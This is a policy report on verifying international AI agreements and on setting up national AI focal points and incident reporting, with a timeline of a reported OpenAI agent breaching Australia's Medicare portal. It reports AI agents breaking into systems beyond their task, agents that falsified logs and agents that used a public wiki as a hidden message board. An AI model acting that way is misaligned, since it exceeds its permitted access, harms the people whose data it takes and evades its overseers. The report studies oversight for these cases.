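*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven provide for on-site inspectors and seven for a registry of chip locations, but only two provide for licensing AI developers or users. The comparison covers technical measures but not institutions, so it does not show whether national or international staff would do the work. The individual proposals divide that work in three main ways.

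### Governments that check each other

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to verify two nuclear arms treaties, the INF Treaty of 1987 and START I of 1991, with their own inspectors and no international agency. START I took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. The United States and the Soviet successor states carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch the gates of certain missile factories and weigh or sometimes x-ray large vehicles as they left, without entering the factories.

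*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a similar arrangement, asking how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral AI agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe a hypothetical early stage of such an agreement. Each year the two governments would confidentially exchange information about their most consequential AI systems, including their capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. The governments would also warn each other before major training runs.

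A contact point could only deliver these papers, and no secretariat would assess them. Each government would therefore need engineers who could notice, for example, that a data centre uses far more electricity than its declared chips require. The United States and China have such engineers, but a smaller country might struggle to find them. It would also learn nothing from an exchange between two other governments.

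*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a halfway arrangement, in which certain member states send representatives to staff a joint technical body.

### States that license, and an agency that checks the states

The proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national regulators. Companies would tell their own government before training a very large model, and might eventually need its approval for the run. Data centres would send usage reports to auditors, and regulators could block the release of a model that failed its safety tests. An International AI Agency would develop common standards and monitor compliance with them.

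A second agreement would stop member countries from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A government would then have a strong reason to fund its AI office properly, because the country could lose access to the chips if it supervised poorly, much as an ozone unit can lose its next grant if it reports late. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies. That would make it easier to set up but would leave out China, the second-largest AI power.

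Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying states instead of firms in *International governance of civilian AI*, published in August 2023. Their International AI Organization would examine whether a country's laws and regulators met a minimum standard. Other members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation already works partly this way. International auditors check whether a country's aviation authority supervises its airlines properly, and the authority inspects the aircraft.

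Certifying states requires few international staff, and companies' secrets can stay with their national regulator. But a state with a capable office and good laws might pass the audit even if its government were running a secret project elsewhere. Belfield's proposed agency would also look at firms and data centres, and might eventually inspect them itself, though Belfield calls the difference between the two plans a matter of degree.

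### An international body on the premises

In the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, international staff would track AI chips directly. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to be in a declared building under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to register these clusters and would have to update the register at least every 90 days. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and a new Coalition Technical Body would have to approve the move.

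The draft also borrows from the arms treaties. American and Chinese inspectors, not the technical body's staff, would approve training runs, and both countries would keep their own verification programmes. The draft therefore follows the third approach for tracking chips and the first for approving training runs.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines a global registry of computing hardware with export controls, chip licences and identity checks on buyers. The plan is harder to classify because it would resemble the superintelligence draft if an international body ran the registry, but would be closer to Belfield's if national offices ran linked registers.

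Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it might be unable to join a treaty or name a focal point in the usual way. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors under an agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

The table sets out the work for national offices under the US–Chinese exchange, Belfield's plan and the superintelligence draft.

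| Task | Governments check each other | State licenses, agency checks | International body checks directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | List data centres and their capacity each year | Collect notices of large data centres | Update the register of chip clusters every 90 days |
| Licences | None in the proposal | Approve large training runs and releases | Enforce the limits; American and Chinese inspectors approve runs |
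| Notifications | Warn the other government of major runs | Share companies' training plans with partner institutes | Report and halt any run found above the limits |
| Inspectors | None at this early stage | Admit auditors to the largest sites, eventually | Host them permanently |
| Secrets | Withhold model weights and algorithms | Give auditors anonymised usage reports | Supervise and log access to training data |

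The notifications in the superintelligence draft concern chips, training and research. The draft would not have obliged the United States to warn Australia about the agent in the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was running that agent, not training it. A government that also wanted warnings about incidents would need a separate rule, although the same office could handle both kinds of notification.

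### One declaration, out and back

Suppose Canada has joined the superintelligence treaty and a Canadian company wants to train a model. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires a report for any above 10²². The company plans a run of 3 × 10²³, 30 times the reporting threshold but less than a third of the limit. By the draft's estimates, 1,000 H100s would finish it in three and a half days.

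1. The company sends Canada's AI office its training code, its data and an estimate of the calculations, as a Canadian law would have to require.
2. The office compares the plan with its register. If the register lists only 600 chips at that address, the office asks about the other 400.
3. The office reports the run to the technical body before training starts. The body's staff examine the code and data at the site or through a secure system.
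4. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data centre check that the company is using only approved methods. Both must agree in writing, and either can refuse.
5. The company starts training. Power meters later show that the chips worked at full load for 12 days. That is enough for slightly more than 10²⁴ calculations, so the company may have trained a banned model.
6. The technical body passes the readings to the United States and China, as it must with all its information. China sends Canada a formal query. Canada has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.
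7. The office obtains the company's logs. They show that the chips spent the other eight and a half days answering customers' questions with an older model, which the treaty allows. Inspectors rerun a sample of the logged work to see whether they get the same results.

The draft leaves Canada to work out its side of this procedure, including the comparison with the register. A contact post could forward the declaration, but only an office with legal power over the company could be sure of getting the company's logs within five days. The office would also need weekend staff, because a query that arrived at 6 p.m. on a Friday would need an acknowledgement by 6 a.m. on Sunday. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for a similar explanation. Scher and colleagues halved that limit because AI moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

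Under Belfield's plan, a Canadian regulator would decide whether the run could go ahead, and the international agency would check that Canada had followed the common standards. Trager's organisation would probably see the declaration only if its auditors picked it as a sample of Canada's work.

### When the government is hiding the breach

The Canadian procedure works only if the office wants to find the answer. A government could order its office to leave a data centre off the register, as Iraq left its secret enrichment programme out of its nuclear accounts. The office's later replies would then match the false register. An honest office can also miss a site, as China's ozone officials missed the workshops that used CFC-11.

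*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking what states declare. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail first as AI developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more but may miss smaller ones, so a government could hide a site with 1,000. By the superintelligence draft's figures, that site could exceed the draft's training limit in under 12 days, and one with 100 H100s could do so in about four months.

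Public records also have large gaps. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It found the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the chips, though it searched only for large sites.

One remedy is to compare a government's register with data the government does not control. If manufacturers' records show that 10,000 chips went to a country and its register lists 8,000, someone has to explain the difference. The drug treaties' paired permits work the same way. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

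This check is weaker when a country makes its own chips, as China has begun to do, because no foreign seller has a matching record. Smuggling also defeats it. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Intelligence agencies could fill some of the gaps, but they may refuse to share evidence that would expose a source.

Sales records show who is buying and how much, information that companies usually keep confidential. Under the superintelligence draft, smaller members would also give up a good deal of privacy to the United States and China, because the technical body could withhold nothing from either.

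Under the scheme proposed in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), missing a scheduled report would be enough to trigger closer scrutiny, so a national office could not hide a secret site just by not reporting.

Direct access gives inspectors better evidence but exposes more secrets. Someone who can see a company's training code may learn how to copy its model, and a military data centre may hold plans that have nothing to do with AI. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. The superintelligence draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, though Scher and colleagues admit that other members may see this as unfair.

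Better technology could reduce the intrusion. Devices attached to the chips, or built into them, might show, without revealing the model, that a company had kept to its declared work. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around these devices until researchers have made much more progress. Ansari cites an estimate that meters inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. Until then, as Scher and Thiergart point out, governments can often make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in. An early treaty would therefore require governments to give up more secrecy and sovereignty than a later one, and they would have less experience of trusting it.

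Governments might not accept those demands for long. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. It would let a member leave after four months' notice. The superintelligence draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters. The national office that had registered the chips would presumably have to help with this.

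The draft's access rules also have a serious gap, because the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. A member that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first means those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping a challenge inspection takes a three-quarters majority of that treaty's council. The American and Chinese intelligence services would still watch each other, but other members could not force an inspection in the two countries where a breach would matter most.

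**Whistleblowers** can reveal a site that doesn't appear in satellite images or sales records. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. A report is more likely when more people know about a project. For example, if each of 50 people on a hypothetical secret project had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be about a 64 per cent chance of at least one report. With ten people, that would fall to 18 per cent. The real chances could be much lower, since loyal colleagues watch one another.

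Whistleblowing provisions would limit a government's sovereignty more plainly than most, because it would have to let its own citizens report state secrets to foreigners. Baker and colleagues favour private channels with a narrow scope, which would limit leaks of unrelated secrets. Scher and colleagues considered paying whistleblowers but noted that governments might see this as rewarding people for betraying their country.

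Under the draft treaty, each state would set up a domestic reporting channel, which the focal point could run. An engineer could reasonably use this channel to report a company's hidden chips, but might be imprisoned for reporting chips that belong to the government. The draft therefore also lets people report directly to the technical body, anonymously if they wish, and requires member states to offer them and their families protection abroad.

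## Where a government could place its AI focal point

Most of these proposals let each government choose which office serves as its focal point. Many large governments already have several agencies that could do the job. These agencies differ in their expertise, in whom they can compel, and in whether they have staff to take calls at night.

### Five possible homes

The ratings below are judgements about a typical government, and some countries will differ.

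| Home | Technical skill | Legal power over companies | Staff at night | Trust abroad | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Low | None | Often, in a duty room | High | Wants to protect relations with other countries |
| AI safety institute | High | Usually none | Rarely | High among other institutes | Needs companies' goodwill to get access to models |
| Existing regulator | Good in its own sector | High in its own sector | Rarely | Varies, as few foreigners know it | Companies fear that a report will lead to a fine |
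| Centre of government | Low | Little, but ministries listen to it | Often | High in a crisis | Wants to avoid political embarrassment |
| Cyber or security agency | High on break-ins, lower on other AI risks | Varies | Usually | High among allies, low among rivals | May also spy on other countries |

Foreign ministries can handle urgent messages even though they lack engineers. Staff at the US nuclear risk reduction centre, which is part of the State Department, could take a message about an AI agent in the middle of the night, though they would have to call someone else to interpret it. Knowing whom to contact is also useful in a crisis. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

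An AI safety institute would understand the messages it received, but it often needs companies' permission to test their models. If it told a foreign government about a company's mistake, that company might be less open next time. A law requiring the institute to pass on certain reports would reduce this problem, because the company could no longer blame the institute for choosing to share them.

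A regulator can demand a company's records, but it can also punish the company for what they contain, so the company's lawyers will want to check every word before sharing anything. Australia has dealt with this in cybersecurity through "limited use" rules, which generally stop agencies from using a company's own account of an incident to penalise it. The government's review of the Medicare breach recommended exploring similar protection for reports of AI incidents and near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

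The centre of government, meaning the leader's own department or office, can get a slow ministry to answer quickly. But its staff also worry about the next day's press coverage, and a new leader may reorganise the office.

Cyber agencies are the most practical choice for handling computer break-ins because they already have duty officers, secure lines and staff who can read server logs. However, many belong to intelligence services. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia's AI complacency* describes the job of Australia's agency as "stealing others' secrets and protecting our own". A government that warns such an agency about a flaw in widely used software may be giving it a tool for espionage, a risk that allies will usually accept but a rival probably won't.

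No single office is well suited to all of a focal point's work. A government can split the work between a duty room and specialists elsewhere, as the nuclear accident convention allows, but it then needs firm rules about when duty officers should wake the specialists.

### The candidates in four countries

The table lists the most likely candidates in the United States, China, Britain and Australia. Australia is included as an example of smaller states that use advanced models but do not build the leading ones.

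| | United States | China | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade |
| AI testing body | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | China AI Safety and Development Association | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Regulator | Several, each for its own sector | Cyberspace Administration | Several, including Ofcom and the Information Commissioner | AI safety regulator, planned |
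| Centre of government | National Security Council | State Council | Cabinet Office | Office of AI |
| Cyber agency | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | National computer emergency team | National Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate |

In June 2025, the US Commerce Department made its Center for AI Standards and Innovation the industry's main government contact for testing commercial models. The centre's agreements with companies are voluntary. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) receives reports of cyberattacks and has a round-the-clock operations centre. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, rather than either of these bodies, has led the talks with Beijing. The Treasury could keep the political side of the talks, but the State Department's risk reduction centre would be better placed to send and receive messages, and the Commerce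 Department's testers would be better placed to assess them.

Among China's candidates, the Cyberspace Administration has the strongest legal powers. It regulates generative AI services offered to the public, requires many of them to register, and receives reports of serious cyber incidents. It is also the country's internet censor and shares its staff with a Communist Party commission, so a foreign company might hesitate to send it details of a model. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, would look more familiar to foreign testers, but it is a network of universities and research institutes and has no power over companies. The foreign ministry is therefore likely to remain the official contact, while one of the other bodies does the technical work.

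Britain already divides the work in practice. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Early Edition* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that companies and public bodies had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Experts at the AI Security Institute had meanwhile told Burnham that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control it. The cyber centre thus receives reports of attacks, while the institute understands the models and can reach the Prime Minister. The cyber centre belongs to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which may make it unsuitable for receiving messages from Moscow or Beijing, but the foreign office could receive them.

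Australia's AI institutions are newer. The government created the Office of AI in July 2026 to oversee the design of national standards. Experts have called for more staff and money for both this office and the AI Safety Institute, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the newspaper that the country had no federal oversight of AI models. Of the Australian AI and cyber bodies in the table, only the Signals Directorate has a long record of handling emergencies. For a country of 27 million people, the directorate's existing duty desk is probably a better place for the telephone than a new office, provided that the AI Safety Institute assesses the information that comes in.

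### What companies have to report

An office can pass on only what it learns, and when a company's own agent misbehaves, the company may be the only one with the evidence. It may not share that evidence when asked. US congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI on 10 August 2026 with questions about its agents' break-ins, including what had happened to the credentials and data they took. In a follow-up letter, he complained of the company's "unwillingness" to provide the information and set a new deadline of 15 September. A contact post would be in much the same position, and its requests would get less publicity.

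Few laws outside the EU require AI companies to report incidents, and the most detailed are in California and New York. The other laws in the table show how national governments handle related reports. Australia's rule on ransom payments, which Protiviti (2026) summarises, applies to victims of cyberattacks and has no provisions specific to AI.

| Law and starting date | Who must report | What they report | Deadline | Recipient |
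|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | Large developers of such models, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Similar incidents | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
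| South Korea's AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations | Results of their risk management, which must include monitoring for safety incidents | None in hours | National science ministry |
| China's rules on cyber incidents, November 2025 | Operators of computer networks | Serious cyber incidents | One hour for critical infrastructure, four for most other operators | Sector supervisors and police, or the provincial cyberspace office |
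| Australia's Cyber Security Act, May 2025 | Businesses with turnover of at least A$3 million, and some critical infrastructure | Ransom payments | 72 hours | Department of Home Affairs and the Signals Directorate |

SB 53 recognises four types of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
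- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and the model causes a death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

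A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement is unusual, and it matters because the agent in the Medicare case was internal.

Even so, SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. The agent took health statistics and hurt nobody. The intrusion at Hugging Face comes closer to the fourth type because the agents falsified logs, but the law would still require a report only if the falsification showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act uses similar definitions, so its shorter deadline would make no difference to an incident like the one in Australia.

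### When the report stops at the state government

The American laws have another weakness for a foreign government, which is that reports go to state authorities, and neither California nor New York can represent the United States. SB 53 allows California to pass a report to the federal government but does not require it to, and the state must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

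Suppose an AI agent run by a San Francisco company disables a hospital's equipment in Chile and a patient dies. If there is no further imminent danger, the company has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. An official there decides whether to forward the report to the federal government. The federal focal point, if there is one, must then work out that Chile is affected and notify its government. By then the Chilean government may already have called the State Department, whose staff would have no information to give it.

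California could also contact Chile directly. That might help the hospital, but Chile could not treat the message as a statement by the American government, and its reply to California might never reach the federal officials who would have to act on it.

The gap between what state and national governments know about AI companies could grow. In November 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed placing independent safety monitors inside AI laboratories and letting state officials intervene if they thought a model might go rogue, according to ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). He also offered the plan as a template for federal rules. If only California adopted it, the state would have a much closer view of the leading companies than the national government does.

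There are two fairly simple remedies. The federal government could agree with both states that they will forward any report with a possible foreign victim within an hour or two. Or Congress could create a federal reporting duty. SB 53 already provides for this by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule.

South Korea's science ministry is part of the national government, so it doesn't have this problem. Under China's rules, many reports go to a province first, but the provincial office must pass the most serious ones to Beijing within an hour.

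### How the Medicare warning travelled

Australia's government also failed to get a warning to the right people quickly, even though the message went straight to a national agency. The timeline below combines the documents that Information Age described with Albanese's account in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Albanese said the incident began on 18 June, while the documents put the break-in early on 19 June Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California.

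| Australian date | What happened | Who newly knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent fails to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then enters the Medicare portal | Nobody, as far as the public record shows |
| 11–12 August | OpenAI finds the break-in while reviewing old model runs and writes it up | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Nobody, because the email sits unread |
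| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff open the email in a daily check of the inbox | Services Australia's cybersecurity team |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing the claim | Other technology executives at the agency |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and report it | Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 18 September | Services Australia contacts its minister | Katy Gallagher |
| 19 September | The news reaches the centre of government | Albanese's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator |
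| 24 September | Albanese speaks to Altman and announces the breach | The public |

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach Prime Minister Albanese. Nobody seems to have known about it for the first 53 days, based on the date of discovery given in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI then knew for 30 days without telling Australia, and the Australian government took another nine days to tell Albanese.

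Altman met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles on 1 September, three weeks into those 30 days, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts better before it spoke to those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon as saying the company had learned that it was better to send partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* reports that authorities were investigating why government systems had missed the breach.

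Services Australia has a cyber operations centre that works around the clock, so a shortage of night staff does not explain the nine days the government took. Another team opened the email on the Friday afternoon, but the centre's analysts joined the case only on the Monday night, more than four days after the email arrived. A written rule to send any message about a live break-in to the operations centre at once could have saved most of a week.

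A general plan is apparently not enough. In an audit that covered Services Australia, the Australian National Audit Office noted that 82 per cent of central government bodies said they had a plan for responding to cyber incidents. It still made ten recommendations to Services Australia, which accepted them all.

The government's review covered missing or unclear reporting duties, thresholds and escalation routes, according to the *Terms of Reference* published by the Prime Minister's department (PM&C). The government has released the review's 18 recommendations but kept its findings secret. Ministers have promised that reporting will be mandatory, and companies will have to report "immediately", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. However, the recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within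 a set time. The official announcement gave no deadline or penalty and did not define a rogue model, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026).

OpenAI reported a later case much faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors its models during testing and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said this enabled OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. No new law or focal point was involved, so the improvement came from quicker detection and the company's recent experience of a public scandal.

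### One incident, three kinds of office

An example shows how much the type of office matters. Suppose an American company's AI agent enters a Norwegian hospital's booking system at 12:00 a.m. Washington time on Monday 3 May 2027, and the American focal point has to warn Norway.

All the times in this example are assumptions. The week for detection is based on the Hugging Face case, in which OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had broken in, according to Fortune (2026). A company that reports voluntarily takes three days, mostly to consult its lawyers. Three days may be too short, since OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that used a German wiki as a message board, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The national authority has a law that requires a report within 24 hours. All three offices need a minister's clearance, which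 takes a day.

| Step | Contact post | Coordinating office | National authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company detects the break-in (assumed) | 168 hours | 168 hours | 168 hours |
| Company tells the office (assumed) | 72 hours | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Government assesses the report (assumed) | 48 hours | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Minister gives clearance (assumed) | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
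| Total | 312 hours | 276 hours | 222 hours |
| Notice leaves for Norway | Midnight as 16 May begins | Noon on 14 May | 6 a.m. on 12 May |

Under all three arrangements, nothing happens until the company discovers the break-in at midnight as Monday 10 May begins.

The company reports to the contact post at 12 a.m. on Thursday the 13th. The duty officer doesn't know who can judge the report, tries the health ministry and the cyber agency, and gets an answer two days later. The minister then approves the notice on Saturday. If the minister's staff don't work at weekends, they can't start on the file until 9 a.m. on Monday, and the notice goes out at 9 a.m. on Tuesday the 18th, 57 hours later than in the table.

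The coordinating office hears about the incident at the same hour on Thursday. It has an agreement with the government's AI testers, who confirm by noon that the agent's behaviour looks accidental and that the hospital should change its passwords. The office can't force the company to send its logs, but the company cooperates.

The company faces a fine if it reports late, so the national authority gets the report at 12 a.m. on Tuesday the 11th. The authority demands the logs immediately, and its engineers finish their assessment by 6 a.m. The notice then waits 24 hours for the minister's approval, four times as long as the assessment took.

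Detection takes up 54 per cent of the total time with a contact post and 76 per cent with a national authority. A national authority saves a worthwhile 90 hours, but even with instant assessment and clearance, the warning could not leave within the first week because detection alone takes that long.

If an alarm at the company detected the break-in within an hour, the totals would fall to 145 hours for the contact post, 109 for the coordinating office and 55 for the national authority. The focal point's own procedures would then matter a good deal. Letting the authority's duty officer send the notice within an hour, without clearance, would cut its total from 55 hours to 32. With slow detection, the same reform would cut the total only from 222 hours to 199. A government that strengthens its focal point should also require companies to monitor their agents, or much of the improvement will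 be wasted.

The example covers only the time until the message leaves Washington. If Norway's office checked its inbox once a day, as Services Australia did, the hospital could lose up to another day before anyone read the warning.

### Rules to write down beforehand

Most of what the office needs on the first night of an incident can be written in a few pages, and the government has to settle it beforehand. Agreements with regulators come first, because a company may send its report to a financial supervisor or a state agency. Each agreement should name the person who forwards reports, specify how quickly they do it and list what a report contains. Laws often forbid regulators to share companies' confidential information, and a promise of cooperation between two agency heads can't override them, so parliament may have to create an exception.

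The duty officer also needs written authority to send an initial notice without clearance. More than a third of the health focal points surveyed in 2019 needed approval from other ministries. A government nervous about giving up this control can limit the authority to a short list of facts:

- the affected system and the time of the break-in
- the company that ran the agent
- the addresses the agent used and how to block it
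- a statement that the government has not yet confirmed the report.

The minister gets a copy at the same time and can add comments later. Statements about motives, blame or compensation still need clearance. This separation would also have suited OpenAI, which waited because it wanted a fuller account.

A deputy should have the same passwords, training and authority as the head of the office. The deputy would cover holidays and illness, and could also step in when an incident involves the ministry that houses the focal point. If an AI agent used by the Norwegian health ministry broke into a Swedish hospital's computer systems, for example, a focal point in that ministry would have an interest in playing it down. The rules should let a deputy from another ministry take over the case.

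Warnings are hard to handle securely because a good one often describes a flaw that someone else could exploit. Head Topics reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use by an attacker had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. OpenAI's email went unread for more than three times those ten hours. Offices should exchange encryption keys in advance and keep technical details out of the version that goes to press officers. They also need to limit how regulators and police may use a company's own report, or companies will send less.

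Drills should begin with an unannounced message at an awkward hour. OpenAI's email would be a good model because it arrived at 2.42 a.m., came from a company rather than a government and went to the wrong address. The organisers should measure the time until someone fixes the affected system, rather than stopping when the focal point acknowledges the message, because Services Australia had opened the email eight days before the Prime Minister's office heard about it. Companies and state governments should take part too.

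All this needs a modest budget. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week. If each employee works 38 hours a week and a fifth of that goes to leave, illness and training, the desk needs 168 ÷ (38 × 0.8) = 5.5 people, or six in practice. At an assumed $150,000 each, they would cost $900,000 a year. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its own records for misbehaving agents, so a year of running the desk would cost less than two days of that search. A small country can spend even less by training the staff of an existing duty room, but it will still need to pay for specialists the duty room can call.
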